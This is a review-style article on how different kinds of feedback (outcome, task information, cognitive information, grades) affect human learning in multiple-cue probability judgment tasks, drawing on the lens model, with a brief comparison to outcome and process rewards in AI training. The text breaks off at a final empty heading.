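# Which kinds of feedback improve learned judgment under uncertainty: evidence from people and its bearing on AI training

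## Judging from uncertain cues, and the kinds of feedback a learner can get

Judgment under uncertainty means estimating something that nobody can yet observe, using information that is only imperfectly related to it. A doctor does this, for example, when using a patient's blood pressure, cholesterol level and electrocardiogram to estimate the risk of death from heart disease. Psychologists call each test result a cue. They call the outcome the doctor is trying to predict, here death or survival, the criterion. In *Comparing Methods of Learning Clinical Prediction from Case Simulations*, Tape, Kripal and Wigton (1992) had 60 medical students make this kind of judgment as they worked through 173 simulated patients, predicting the risk of cardiovascular death from the presence or absence of five risk factors.

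A sound judgment in such a task can still prove wrong. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients with a certain set of results die. A doctor who puts their risk at 10% has made the best judgment those results allow, even though some of the patients will die. A doctor who puts it at 2% has made a serious error, but nine times out of ten the patient lives, and 2% then looks closer to what happened than 10% does. After five patients, it is more likely than not that none has died and the record shows no sign of the error, though several hundred patients would make it plain. Much of the research on feedback concerns this gap between the quality of a judgment and the result of a single case.

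### Brunswik, Smedslund and the first experiments

The research began with Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist who worked mainly on perception. People infer an object's size or distance from cues such as the image on the retina, and each cue can mislead. Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens between the object and the person's judgment of it. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) credits the original analogy to his colleague Fritz Heider, who, unlike Brunswik, had little interest in experiments or measurement. Brunswik also held that judgment could "never become foolproof", partly because the person is an imperfect machine but more because the cues are undependable.

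In 1951 Brunswik and Herma showed that people learn such unreliable relations. They placed the heavier objects in one hand more often than in the other, at odds of two to one or four to one, and this was enough to induce an illusion of weight. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, traces the study of learning from several cues at once to the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund, who published two experiments in 1955, one with college students and one with 13- and 14-year-olds. Smedslund concluded that people can learn this way, but slowly and inefficiently, and that they differ widely in how fast and how much they learn. Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, and his own students in the United States then built a research programme on the method, as did Mats Björkman and Berndt Brehmer in Sweden. Holzworth's bibliography lists 315 publications.

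### A typical experiment, step by step

The method is called multiple-cue probability learning, or MCPL. The experimenter builds an artificial task and so knows its rules exactly. In an experiment Todd and Hammond published in 1965, students looked at cards showing a circle with a chord across it and a pointer on its edge. They had to guess a number on the back of each card from the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and the pointer.

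Rose (1974), in *The Impact of Evaluative Feedback on Learning and Performance*, used a similar task, presented as stock market forecasting. Each group had only five students, so the thesis is more useful for its procedure than for its results.

1. Rose drew each day's market change at random from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. This was the criterion.
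2. He made up the forecasts of three stockbrokers by adding random error to the true change. The standard deviation of the error was 15 points for Broker 1, 5 for Broker 2 and 10 for Broker 3. These forecasts were the cues, and nobody told the students which broker was the good one.
3. On each trial a student read the three forecasts and wrote down a prediction. On day 42, for example, the brokers forecast −11.3, +1.9 and +5.4.
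4. For the first 40 days the students got no feedback. For the next 40, one group learned the actual change after each prediction and copied it onto the answer sheet, while the other groups heard only a grade such as "good" or "bad".
5. Afterwards Rose used linear regression to work out how much weight each student had given each broker, and compared those weights with the best ones.

If the brokers' errors are independent, the best weights for their forecasts follow from the size of those errors and are about 0.07 for Broker 1, 0.62 for Broker 2 and 0.16 for Broker 3. With these weights, a student should have forecast a rise of 1.2 points on day 42. A plain average of the three forecasts, which many of Rose's students said they used, gives a fall of 1.3 points. Even the best weights leave an error with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a student who knew everything about the brokers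 would still see outcomes that differed from their forecasts day after day.

In other experiments, people predict which of two events will happen. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, had 972 students predict on each of 300 trials whether a left or a right arrow would appear on a screen. The cues were the shape of a figure, square or triangle, and the direction of the bars inside it. The students had three seconds to answer and then saw the arrow for two seconds. In one version, one cue did not help predict the arrow and the other predicted it correctly about four times in five, so the best possible strategy was wrong on 18% of trials.

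### The lens model equation

Counting errors does not show where they come from. For that, researchers use an equation that Hammond and his colleagues introduced in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker simplified the same year. It rests on two regressions over the same cases. One finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the criterion, and the other finds the weighted sum that best predicts the person's judgments. The equation is

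r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

and its terms are these:

- **r_a, achievement**, is the correlation between the person's judgments and the criterion.
- **R_e, predictability**, is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear rule's predictions of it. It belongs to the task, and no learner can change it.
- **R_s, consistency**, is the correlation between the person's judgments and the linear rule that best describes them. It falls when the person treats similar cases differently from one trial to the next.
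- **G, matching**, is the correlation between the predictions of the two rules. It equals 1 when the person's weights are as good as the best ones.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two regressions leave over. It rises above zero if the person correctly uses a curved relation or a combination of cues that a weighted sum misses, or relies on a cue the researcher left out.

We can prove this by scaling the criterion and the judgments to a standard deviation of 1 and splitting each into its linear prediction plus a remainder. In a regression, the remainders do not correlate with the cues, so the correlation between judgment and criterion is the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two remainders. The predictions have standard deviations R_e and R_s and correlate at G, so their covariance is the first product. The remainders have standard deviations √(1 − R_e²)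 and √(1 − R_s²) and correlate at C, so their covariance is the second.

In most laboratory tasks, the experimenter adds random noise to a linear rule, so the remainders contain no pattern a person could learn. C is then about zero, and achievement is G × R_e × R_s. If a task has R_e = 0.8 and a person has G = 0.9 and R_s = 0.8, achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. Perfect weights would raise it to 0.64, while applying the same slightly wrong weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.72. Doing both would raise it to 0.8, the most the task allows.

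These figures are close to real ones. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 task environments and found an average predictability of 0.79, consistency of 0.80 and matching of 0.81, with C at 0.05. Average achievement was 0.55. They estimated that it would rise to 0.64 if each person's judgments were replaced by that person's own rule, applied without slips. So people lose a good deal of accuracy by applying their own rules inconsistently.

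Matching can be high even when the weights look far from ideal. In Rose's task, someone who always averaged the three brokers' forecasts equally would have a G of about 0.92 and a long-run achievement of about 0.85, out of a possible 0.92 or so. The three forecasts usually point the same way, so the exact weights matter less than one might expect.

The equation is most useful for explaining a low score. In the first study to apply the lens model to clinical work, ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and their median achievement was 0.47. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) report in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* that the best linear rule based on four cues from the test reached only 0.479, so the clinicians had little left to gain from those cues. When they also had the patients'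 spoken responses, their median rose to 0.64. In another early analysis, Hammond and his colleagues compared three groups of clinicians with different amounts of training. The groups were equally consistent, and the better-trained clinicians differed only in matching the task more closely.

The terms may not vary independently in real people. Brehmer argued that an unpredictable task makes people less consistent, because they keep changing their rule in response to noisy results. Karelaia and Hogarth found a correlation of 0.52 between predictability and consistency in field studies, but no such relation in the laboratory.

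### Kinds of feedback

After a trial or a block of trials, a learner can receive several kinds of feedback. The most common is outcome feedback, the true value of the criterion. In 1965 Todd and Hammond introduced an alternative, cognitive feedback, which describes the task and how the learner judges. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) divides cognitive feedback into three parts, following a 1989 review. The sample messages below are for a student in Rose's task who always averages the brokers.

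| Kind | What the learner finds out | Sample message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome feedback | What the criterion turned out to be | "The market rose 3 points today." |
| Task information | How the cues relate to the criterion | "The brokers' forecasts correlate 0.63, 0.90 and 0.67 with the market." |
| Cognitive information | How the learner's own judgments depend on the cues | "You have been giving all three brokers the same weight." |
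| Functional validity information | How well the learner's judgments fit the task | "Your predictions correlate 0.85 with the market." |
| Instruction before practice | Facts about the task, before the first trial | "All three brokers make mistakes, but Broker 2 makes the smallest." |

Instruction can have the same content as task information and differ only in when it is given. In a 1965 experiment, for instance, Hammond and Summers told one group nothing about the form of the task, told another that one of the two cues had a curved relation to the criterion, and told a third which cue it was.

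The lens model equation helps explain why these messages might have different effects. Suppose a student misses the market by 6 points. The miss may come from noise that no one could have predicted, from poor weights, or from a slip in applying good ones, and the student can't tell which from the outcome alone. Task information shows the student directly what the weights should be. Cognitive information by itself does not, because, as Castellan pointed out, people who know only their own weights have nothing to compare them with. Functional validity information shows a student how much room there is for improvement, but not which broker to trust more.

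Some feedback falls between these kinds. The grades Rose gave his students carried less information than the outcome itself. The "probability feedback" Tape and colleagues gave their students carried more, because it showed them the correct probability of death after each case. A student who said 10% for a patient whose risk was 10% would see 10% whether or not the patient died, so luck didn't affect the feedback. But this requires knowing the true probability, which is easy enough with simulated patients and rarely possible with real ones.

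Researchers disagree about what "cognitive feedback" means. Dhami and Mumpower use it for all three parts, as Todd and Hammond did. Karelaia and Hogarth use it for cognitive information alone. Tape and colleagues use it for showing the correct weights beside the learner's own, which is task information plus cognitive information. A finding that cognitive feedback does not help is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the learners saw.

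### Rewards in AI training

Developers of AI models face a similar choice. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the model's final answer or on what happened. A process reward is a score for the steps the model took to reach its answer.

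Outcome rewards closely resemble outcome feedback, and on a forecasting task they are noisy in the same way: a model that gives an event a well-founded 10% will score poorly whenever the event occurs. Process rewards have no exact counterpart among the kinds of feedback above. Like task information, they draw on someone's knowledge of what good reasoning about the problem looks like, but the model receives only a score, not an account of how the cues relate to the criterion. Rose's students saw 40 outcomes and Castellan's saw 300, and both groups had to remember them, whereas a model can train on many thousands without forgetting or tiring. Does such a learner still benefit from a signal about how it weighed the evidence, or can it learn as well from outcomes alone if it sees enough of them?

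## What people learn from outcomes alone

People can learn a good deal from outcomes when the task is simple. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials to learn how three cues predicted a number. Holzworth reports that average achievement was about 0.73, while the best linear rule would have reached 0.83. The best weights for the cues were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the weights people used averaged about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. People ranked the cues correctly but weighted them too equally. The correct ranking was already clear after 40 trials.

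In a companion experiment, 29 nurses learned to weight the cues in the right order within 20 trials. After 100 trials, the experimenters made the best cue useless and the useless one best. The nurses adjusted more slowly than they had first learned, and their weights didn't match the new order until the third block of 20 trials after the change.

By a rough calculation from the lens model equation, the 57 people lost more accuracy by applying their rules inconsistently than by having slightly wrong rules. The correlation between a person's judgments and the best rule's predictions equals matching (G) times consistency (R_s), because the remainders don't correlate with the cues. Peterson and his colleagues found that this correlation was about 0.85 and that consistency was about 0.90, so matching must have been about 0.94. (These are averages over people, so they don't multiply out exactly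 and imply an achievement of 0.71, not 0.73.) People would have reached about 0.78 with the same weights and perfect consistency, but only 0.75 with perfect weights and the same consistency.

### How much the outcomes could have taught

Perhaps 200 noisy outcomes simply don't contain enough information to do better. We can check this by asking how well a statistical method would do with the same outcomes. Least squares, the standard method, picks the weights that would have made the squared errors on past trials as small as possible. If there are k independent cues with equal variance, its matching after n trials is approximately

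G ≈ 1 − (k − 1)(1 − R_e²) / (2nR_e²)

The derivation is short:

1. Scale the cues and the criterion to a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the best weights then add up to R_e², and the noise that no rule can predict has a variance of 1 − R_e².
2. After n trials, least squares misses each of the best weights by a random amount with a variance of about (1 − R_e²)/n.
3. Picture the k weights as an arrow in k dimensions. G is the cosine of the angle between the learner's arrow and the best one. An error along the arrow changes only its length, which doesn't affect a correlation. Errors in the other k − 1 directions turn it.
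4. The squared angle is therefore about (k − 1)(1 − R_e²)/(nR_e²), and the cosine of a small angle is about 1 minus half its square.

With three cues and a predictability of 0.83, G is about 0.98 after 20 trials and 0.995 after 100. A learner who applied the 20-trial weights consistently would reach an achievement of about 0.81. People reached 0.73 with ten times as many trials, so a shortage of information can't explain why they fell short.

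Curved relations make little difference. A regression can allow for a curve by adding the square of each cue, so three cues count as six, and G is still about 0.99 after 100 trials. Outcomes become scarce when a task has both many cues and a lot of noise. With ten cues and a predictability of 0.5, a difficulty few laboratory tasks reached, even least squares has a G of only about 0.93 after 200 trials.

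### Where learning is slow or absent

People do much worse when a cue is negatively related to the criterion, so that high values of one go with low values of the other. In a 1968 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Naylor and Clark gave nine groups of ten students 200 trials with a single cue, whose correlation with the criterion ranged from −0.8 to 0.8. Students' judgments followed the cue more closely than the criterion did when the relation was positive, and less closely when it was negative. Schmitt and Dudycha (1975) gave 80 students tasks with two cues and found no learning when both cues were negatively related to the criterion.

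Least squares fits negative relations as easily as positive ones, and people can learn both about equally well if they have some reason to expect a negative relation. Muchinsky and Dudycha (1975) had students predict a loan applicant's credit score from monthly debts and number of creditors, and found that they did about as well with negative relations as with positive ones. Students who saw the same numbers labelled only "Cue 1" and "Cue 2" did better with positive relations. Sniezek, Dudycha and Schmitt (1978) found that students could use a negative rule immediately once they had thorough instructions, so the difficulty seems to be in thinking of the rule rather than applying it.

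People also have trouble learning curved relations. Sheets and Miller (1974) compared rising lines, falling lines, U-shapes and inverted U-shapes, and found that people learned the straight relations better. Their results suggested that people first look for a rising line and only later for a curve. With enough practice, though, people can learn curved relations. Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969) had students estimate the age of simulated blood cells over 640 trials, and most came to use the relation in their version of the task, which was either multiplicative or exponential. In his review of the early work, Rose says that people find it easier to learn which cue to use than to learn the shape of its relation to the criterion. Learning both at once is especially hard.

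Additional cues also slow people's learning, even when the cues are irrelevant. In an experiment Holzworth dates to 1973, Castellan gave 595 students 400 trials with one useful cue and varying numbers of useless ones. The useless cues lowered accuracy, and this effect shrank with practice but never disappeared. It was largest when the useful cue was only moderately reliable.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

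In 1972 Hammond and Summers proposed that learning a judgment task takes two separate things: knowledge of the task, which G measures, and control over the use of that knowledge, which R_s measures. They argued that poor performance often comes from poor control. The figures from Peterson's experiment and later results in Holzworth's bibliography fit this argument. Gray (1979) found that 44 students were better at finding a workable rule than at sticking to it. Sniezek (1980) found that people remembered past events well enough but didn't consistently apply what they remembered when predicting new ones.

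Outcome feedback can weaken control, meaning that people apply what they know less consistently. Among the 160 students in Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976), those who saw outcomes were less consistent than those who did not. In a second experiment, in 1977, Schmitt's group again found lower consistency with outcomes, but people's weights matched the task's slightly better. So outcomes may teach people the weights while making them apply those weights less consistently, and the net effect will depend on how much they still have to learn. Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) found that outcomes impeded people who already had information about the task.

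The inconsistency in people's judgments seems to be unsystematic, rather than the result of a subtle rule that the regression misses. In 1978, Brehmer compared the usual measure of inconsistency with how closely people repeated their own judgments when they saw the same cue again, and the two agreed. He also trained people on one part of the cue's range and tested them on another. They were just as inconsistent there, so they can't have been merely recalling particular outcomes from earlier trials.

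### Changing one's rule after random error

As Brehmer argued, part of the inconsistency may come from people changing their rule in response to noise. Suppose someone in Peterson's task knows the best rule perfectly but shifts each prediction by half of their previous miss, which is almost all noise. Their knowledge score (G) is still 1, but their consistency falls to about 0.93 and their achievement to 0.77.

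The most direct test is a 1977 dissertation by Howson, which Holzworth summarises. Howson first taught all participants the whole task, so no one needed feedback to discover the rule. One group then got no feedback, another got noisy outcomes, and a third got calculated values without the noise. The third group did best, and the group with noisy outcomes did worst. When people who had been working without feedback began to receive noisy outcomes, their accuracy fell, though they believed it was rising.

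An earlier study by Holzworth and Doherty (1976) supports the same conclusion. Adding the best rule's prediction to the ordinary outcome did not help people. In a second experiment, they gave people either the best rule's prediction or lens model feedback without the outcomes, and consistency rose sharply. People seem to have been unable to ignore the noise in the outcomes even when they also had the best rule's prediction. These experiments are good evidence that noise disrupts people's use of a rule they already have, but they provide less evidence about why people fail to find the rule.

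### Testing rules in a fixed order

To explain this, Brehmer proposed in 1974 that people learn by testing rules they already know, starting with the most familiar and moving to another if it fails, rather than by gradually adjusting weights. In five experiments, he measured how readily different rules came to mind and compared this with how people learned. A rising line came to mind most readily, followed by a falling line, with a U-shape last. The same order predicted how fast people learned each relation, and by their own reports, they tested the rules in that order.

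This would explain why outcomes can mislead. Someone who expects a rule that always works will reject even the correct one after a few misses and keep searching. *In One Word: Not from Experience* (Brehmer, 1980) concludes that experience alone often fails to improve people's judgment, because they look for confirming evidence, neglect negative evidence and assume that a causal rule lies behind what they see.

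Two sets of results from Brehmer's own group count against the simplest version of this account. The first challenges the assumption that people have a fixed stock of rules. In 1975 Brehmer found that students could learn J-shaped relations, which the 1974 model had not predicted. He suggested that people might construct new rules as well as choose from existing ones. After later work, he came to think that people build rules from familiar elements in memory and use outcomes only to test them.

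Telling people that no perfect rule exists didn't improve their judgment in two experiments, which suggests that believing in one isn't their main problem. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna (1978) told people that the task was probabilistic and, in some conditions, told them to use a statistical strategy. According to Holzworth, people who learned about the uncertainty didn't adopt statistical strategies, and those instructed to use one did no better. In an earlier experiment with 32 students, those who were told how large an error to expect from the best possible strategy did worse than those who weren't. Brehmer concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out a statistical strategy, even when they understand that they need one. That is possible, but these experiments tested only brief instructions, and longer training might work.

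### Interference and working memory

The cues may also interfere with one another. In 1973 Brehmer had 96 high school students learn two single-cue tasks at the same time. They responded to the two cues more similarly than people who learned the tasks separately, and a weak cue disturbed the learning of a strong one more than the reverse. The same pattern appears in Peterson's data, where people gave the best cue too little weight and the worst too much.

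Limited working memory could cause both interference and slow learning, since people have to hold several cues in mind while comparing a prediction with what happened. In *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017), people learned better if they had greater working memory capacity, had fewer cues, or saw the cues as graphics instead of numbers. But extra cues did not hurt people with less capacity significantly more than others, as they should have if memory were the main reason that extra cues cause trouble.

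Removing much of the memory load doesn't solve the problem either. In a 1977 experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, Lindberg and Brehmer gave some students the full range of outcomes for every combination of cues, including the average, and let some choose which combinations to examine and in what order. Both kinds of help improved performance, but students who had both and used the best rules still applied them imperfectly. Forgetting is also an unlikely cause, because Brehmer and Lindberg (1973) found that people who had learned a single-cue task showed no loss after a week.

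These results need more than one explanation. For simple tasks with positive cues, the best-supported explanation is that people learn roughly the right weights but apply them inconsistently, partly because they react to noise. When relations are negative or curved, the main difficulty seems to be that people are slow to consider the right rule.

### Do people know what they have learned?

In *Insight and Strategy in Multiple-Cue Learning*, Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006) had people predict the weather from four cards, each only loosely related to the outcome. During learning, they asked people how strongly each card predicted the weather and how much they were relying on it. People learned the task and answered both questions accurately. These results challenged earlier, more pessimistic claims that people could do well in such tasks without knowing how they did it, and that many relied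 on crude strategies such as attending to one card.

The researchers also estimated each person's weights over a moving window of trials to see how they changed. The apparent use of crude strategies was largely a result of gradual learning. Someone who adjusts the weights gradually will at first have a noticeable weight on only the strongest card, and so will look like a person who has chosen to use one card and ignore the rest. At least for tasks of this kind, this is an alternative to Brehmer's view that people test one rule after another. The evidence for rule-testing is best for curved relations, which the four-card task does not involve.

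Some older research also found this kind of insight. Brehmer and Qvarnström (1973) had 60 students make judgments in an invented medical task. The students couldn't work out the best weights from experience, but Holzworth notes that they could report the weights they were using. People seem to know much less about how accurate they are. Armelius and Armelius (1976) found that students' confidence depended on how well they thought they had done, which was unrelated to how well they had actually done. People may therefore be able to describe their rule correctly without knowing whether it needs changing.

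### The right value or only a score

Many learners never see the true value of what they are predicting. A student may get only a grade, and a model in reinforcement learning gets only a score. Someone who predicts 20 and is told the answer was 26 knows both the size and the direction of the error, but if they are told only that the prediction was "bad", they don't know whether to go up or down.

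Rose compared the two in his stock market task. He expected that finer grades would help, because they carry more information. The opposite happened:

| Feedback in trials 41–80 | Achievement before feedback | Achievement with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The actual market change | 0.858 | 0.891 |
| Two grades | 0.893 | 0.833 |
| Three grades | 0.908 | 0.786 |
| Five grades | 0.869 | 0.708 |

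Achievement fell under grading mostly because students became less consistent. Across students, achievement correlated at 0.90 with consistency and only 0.33 with matching. Rose suggested that students with good rules had abandoned them after bad grades. His grading was harsh. Someone using the best possible rule would have earned "good" only about half the time in the two-grade group, and students in the five-grade group got "bad" or "very bad" on more than two thirds of trials. Each group had only five students, so the order of the three graded groups could easily be due to chance. The general drop under grading is more believable, because a larger set of experiments found that harsh scores can have a similar effect.

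*Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) reports those experiments. Participants saw a number, W, and chose another number between 1 and 1,000. The correct choice was 20 × W − 1,020, plus a little noise, so W correlated 0.99 with it. Participants then saw a score, 500 − α × (miss)², and two other unexplained numbers, but not the scoring formula or the correct choice. The researchers varied α, so a miss of 50 earned 475 points under the most lenient scoring and −750 under the harshest.

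In the first experiment, 121 people each completed two rounds of 30 trials. In the second round, the average miss was 150 under lenient scoring, 106 under intermediate scoring and 161 under harsh scoring. These results are poor for such a predictable task. Someone who ignored the cue and always answered 380, the average correct value, would have missed by about 113.

Hogarth and colleagues explain the advantage of intermediate scoring by two opposing effects. When scoring is too lenient, good and bad answers earn nearly the same points, so people can learn little from their scores. When it is too harsh, almost every answer looks like a failure, and people keep switching strategies. Their judgments were indeed more erratic under harsh scoring. Paying people for points clearly improved performance under lenient scoring but had no effect under harsh scoring.

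In the fifth experiment, people saw the correct value as well as the score. Their average miss in the second round was 29. Under harsh scoring it was between 16 and 19, about as low as the noise allowed, and harsh scoring no longer made people more erratic. The comparison with the first experiment is imperfect because the participants were different and the researchers excluded 11 of the 90, ten of them from the harsh conditions. Still, the difference is very large. Luck in the outcomes can't explain it, because this task had almost none. People who saw only the score struggled because they could see that they had missed but not which way to adjust.

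## Feedback about how cues relate to outcomes

Even the correct value doesn't show people which cue caused their error. Todd and Hammond's 1965 experiment with the circle, chord and pointer compared outcomes with a message about the cues. Seventy-two students at the University of Colorado worked in three groups. One group saw the number on the back of the card after each guess. Another learned how strongly each cue was related to the number and how strongly their own guesses depended on that cue. A third group got both. Holzworth reports that the message about the cues helped people more than the outcomes did, and that people who got both did no better than people who got the message alone.

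The people who got both the message and the outcomes did as well as the message group, so the message group's success was probably not due only to never seeing a noisy outcome. In an experiment Newton published the same year, nobody saw outcomes. People predicted school grade averages from four cues, and five groups received their own achievement score along with varying amounts of further information. Accuracy rose significantly in the three groups that learned how the cues correlated with grades. In Nystedt and Magnusson (1973), 12 experienced students judged the achievement of 30 others from five test results. They also did substantially better when they knew how well each test predicted achievement. Learning about their own judgments gave them no further benefit.

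Hammond, Summers and Deane found that showing people outcomes could even do harm. They split 30 students into three groups, which received outcomes after every trial, information about the task, or both. The group that received both did worse than the group that received only the information. The size of the harm is uncertain because the experiment was small and Todd and Hammond had seen no such loss, but Howson's similar result makes the effect itself more believable.

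The advantage of task information doesn't depend on noise, however. *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties* (Adelman, 1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback that included information about the task. If the names of the cues gave no hint of how they worked, cognitive feedback led to higher achievement even when the cues predicted the criterion perfectly. Luck can't have misled anyone in that condition, so people must also have had trouble working out the rule from entirely reliable outcomes.

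*Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue* describes an experiment in which 96 people sorted human-like figures into categories using four facial cues. After each figure, one group was told "right" or "wrong", another was told the correct category, and a third saw the value of each cue. A fourth group received the linear rule that connected the cues to the categories. This group finished with better knowledge of the task, applied it more consistently and judged more accurately than people who received only outcome feedback.

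### When people have beliefs of their own

Most judgments outside the laboratory involve cues with familiar names, which lead people to expect certain relations between cues and outcomes. When the content of the task suggested the true relations, Adelman's 60 students did as well with outcome feedback as with cognitive feedback, since in effect they already had the task information. When the content suggested the wrong relations, cognitive feedback did no better than outcome feedback in Adelman's 1977 dissertation, and both did poorly. Cognitive feedback did better only after Adelman took steps to keep people highly motivated. Two small follow-up experiments, with ten students in all, indicated that the success of cognitive feedback also depended on how many blocks of trials people had and whether they found the feedback credible.

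Miller (1971) found a similar conflict in a much larger group. Forty-nine clinicians, 49 statisticians and 346 first-year students predicted the examination results of 90 students from three cues. Everyone knew the cues correlated +0.48, −0.32 and +0.18 with the results. The cues had true labels, false labels or none. When a label clashed with the stated correlation, everyone except the statisticians did worse. Telling people how a cue relates to the outcome is therefore not enough to make them use it that way, at least if they already believe something different about it.

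### Separating the parts of cognitive feedback

Many of these experiments gave people facts about the task together with facts about their own judgments. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor concluded that the facts about the task caused the improvement. The studies they compared differed in many other ways, so the conclusion needed a test within one experiment.

Balzer and colleagues ran that test in 1992. They asked 133 students to predict how many games major league baseball teams had won. A week later, each student received one of five kinds of feedback and made the predictions again.

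| What students received | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | The baseline |
| Cognitive information alone | No better than nothing |
| Task information alone | Better than nothing |
| Task and cognitive information | No better than task information alone |
| Task, cognitive and functional validity information | No better than task information alone |

The students' ratings of how understandable and helpful the feedback was did not differ between the groups, so those who had learned nothing useful evidently didn't realize it.

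The experiment had about 27 students in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from cognitive information. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues repeated it with 323 students, about 80 for each kind of message, in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* (1994). Performance again improved only with task information. It made little difference whether students saw numbers or graphs, or whether the feedback came in its usual form or an expanded one.

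Cognitive information adds so little because it often tells people what they already know. The experiments on insight showed that people can often report the weights they are using. Once they have the right weights, they also have little use for a description of the wrong ones. Schmitt, Coyle and King (1976) found an exception in their experiments, where cognitive information improved achievement and matching, but only when students also had task information and the task was highly predictable.

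### What the message has to contain

Some true information about a task doesn't help people. Telling people that the task was probabilistic didn't help them in Brehmer and Kuylenstierna's study, or in the experiments the two had run with Liljergren in 1975 and 1976. People who were told this found the correct rule no more often than others and changed their rules just as much. Johansson and Brehmer (1979) tried a more concrete explanation, telling students that perfect prediction required a second cue they couldn't see, but that didn't help either.

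None of these messages contained guidance on how to use a particular cue. The useful facts are a cue's direction, its weight and the shape of its relation to the criterion.

**Direction** usually matters most. Take the task that Peterson and his colleagues used, with best weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and assume that the cues are independent. Someone who knows only that all three relations are positive, and weights the cues equally, has a matching score (G) of 0.93. Someone who knows the exact sizes of the weights but has the middle cue backwards has a G of only 0.44:

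(0.50² − 0.33² + 0.17²) / (0.50² + 0.33² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.44

People are also slow to work out negative cues from outcomes, so telling them a cue's direction gives them the information they are most likely to lack. Chasseigne, Mullet and Stewart (1997) tested this with adults in three age groups. People over 65 learned a task with three positive cues nearly as well as people in their twenties, but did much worse when one cue was negative. Describing how each cue related to the outcome improved the judgments of people aged 20–30 and 65–75, but not of those aged 76–90, who seem to have had trouble using the negative cue as well as discovering it.

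People have the same need in tasks where each cue has only two values. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three such experiments, in which feedback helped if people could infer from it which way each cue pointed. People then seem to have added up the cues, even though the task did not follow a linear rule. Castellan found no benefit from feedback about the cues, perhaps partly because people lacked this information.

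People find **weights** easier to use than one might expect. In 1977 Brehmer and Johansson had 32 students judge the severity of invented diseases from two symptoms, after telling them that one symptom counted two, three, four or five times as much as the other. The students reproduced all four ratios about equally well. They took "twice the weight" to mean that a given change in one symptom should move the judgment twice as far as the same change in the other. A statistician might instead measure a cue's weight by how much of the variation in the outcome it explains. If the cues are independent, a two-to-one ratio in how far they move the judgment is a four-to-one ratio in variation explained, so it matters which measure the feedback uses.

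But how importance is stated doesn't matter very much. If people in Peterson's task used the explained variation as their weights, G would still be 0.97. Schmitt, Coyle and Saari (1977) compared these ways of stating importance in a task with highly correlated cues. Students who received the equivalent of explained variation matched the task significantly less well than students who received regression weights or plain correlations, but the differences were very small. Students who received no task information matched it best. When cues are highly correlated, many different sets of weights give nearly the same predictions, so task information probably could not have improved students' judgments much.

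The shape of the relation between a cue and an outcome is hard to convey in a single number. Castellan describes a study in which Hammond told people how strong a curved relation was, using a figure based on its correlation. The figure did not improve their judgments, but graphs and verbal descriptions did. The figure doesn't show whether the relation rises, falls or does both. People can do well when they know the shape. Steinmann (1976) gave 24 students statistical information about three tasks, the hardest of which combined a falling line, a U-shape and an inverted U-shape. The students performed very well on all three tasks.

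Knowing a nonlinear rule doesn't make it easy to apply. Brehmer and Svensson (1976) trained 72 students to use one. The students improved somewhat with practice, but cognitive feedback helped them no more than outcome feedback did.

### Training doctors on simulated cases

Doctors often learn late, or not at all, whether a judgment was right. Robert Wigton and his colleagues therefore tried to teach medical students directly how much weight to give each finding. In experiments published in 1984 and 1986, the students diagnosed urinary tract infections in simulated patients. For some students, a computer calculated the weight they were giving each finding and displayed it beside the correct weight. These students became more accurate than those who learned only whether each patient had the infection. Those who saw only outcomes partly corrected their weights for the most important findings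 but hardly changed their weights for the less important ones.

Experienced doctors also improved. In a study by Wigton, Poses and colleagues (1990), 11 doctors at student health services estimated the probability that a patient with a sore throat would have a positive culture. The doctors heard a lecture, then had feedback sessions on simulated cases after one, three and six months. Over the six months, their estimates became more accurate and moved closer to the statistical model's. Twelve second-year medical students improved similarly.

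A 1992 trial by Poses and colleagues is more informative than studies of simulated patients, whose cases are tidier than real ones. It measured 14 experienced doctors' judgments about 885 real patients, before and after training. All the doctors attended a lecture, and seven also used the computer program and received regular reports on how common the disease was. Holzworth notes that the full programme improved judgments more than the lecture alone did, and brought them closer to the prediction rule. Doctors who had only the lecture moved further from the rule. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the feedback on weights, because the reports might have helped too. It was also small, with only seven doctors in each group.

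The main exception is the experiment by Tape and colleagues on the risk of cardiovascular death. Their students judged 40 real cases before and after working through simulated ones. Students who saw the correct weights beside their own did no better on any measure of learning than students who had no feedback. Those who saw the correct probability for each patient improved markedly.

This result doesn't show that outcomes are better than task information, because the correct probability, unlike an outcome, isn't affected by luck. Weights also don't give the overall level of risk, so a student can weight all five risk factors perfectly and still put every patient's risk 20 points too high. That would explain why learning the weights didn't correct the overall level of the students' estimates, but not why the students didn't get better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Tape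 and his colleagues suggest that weights are most useful when the relations are complex and people don't know how to combine the cues. Their task had five simple yes-or-no factors, and the students already applied their weights very consistently.

### Is this learning or instruction?

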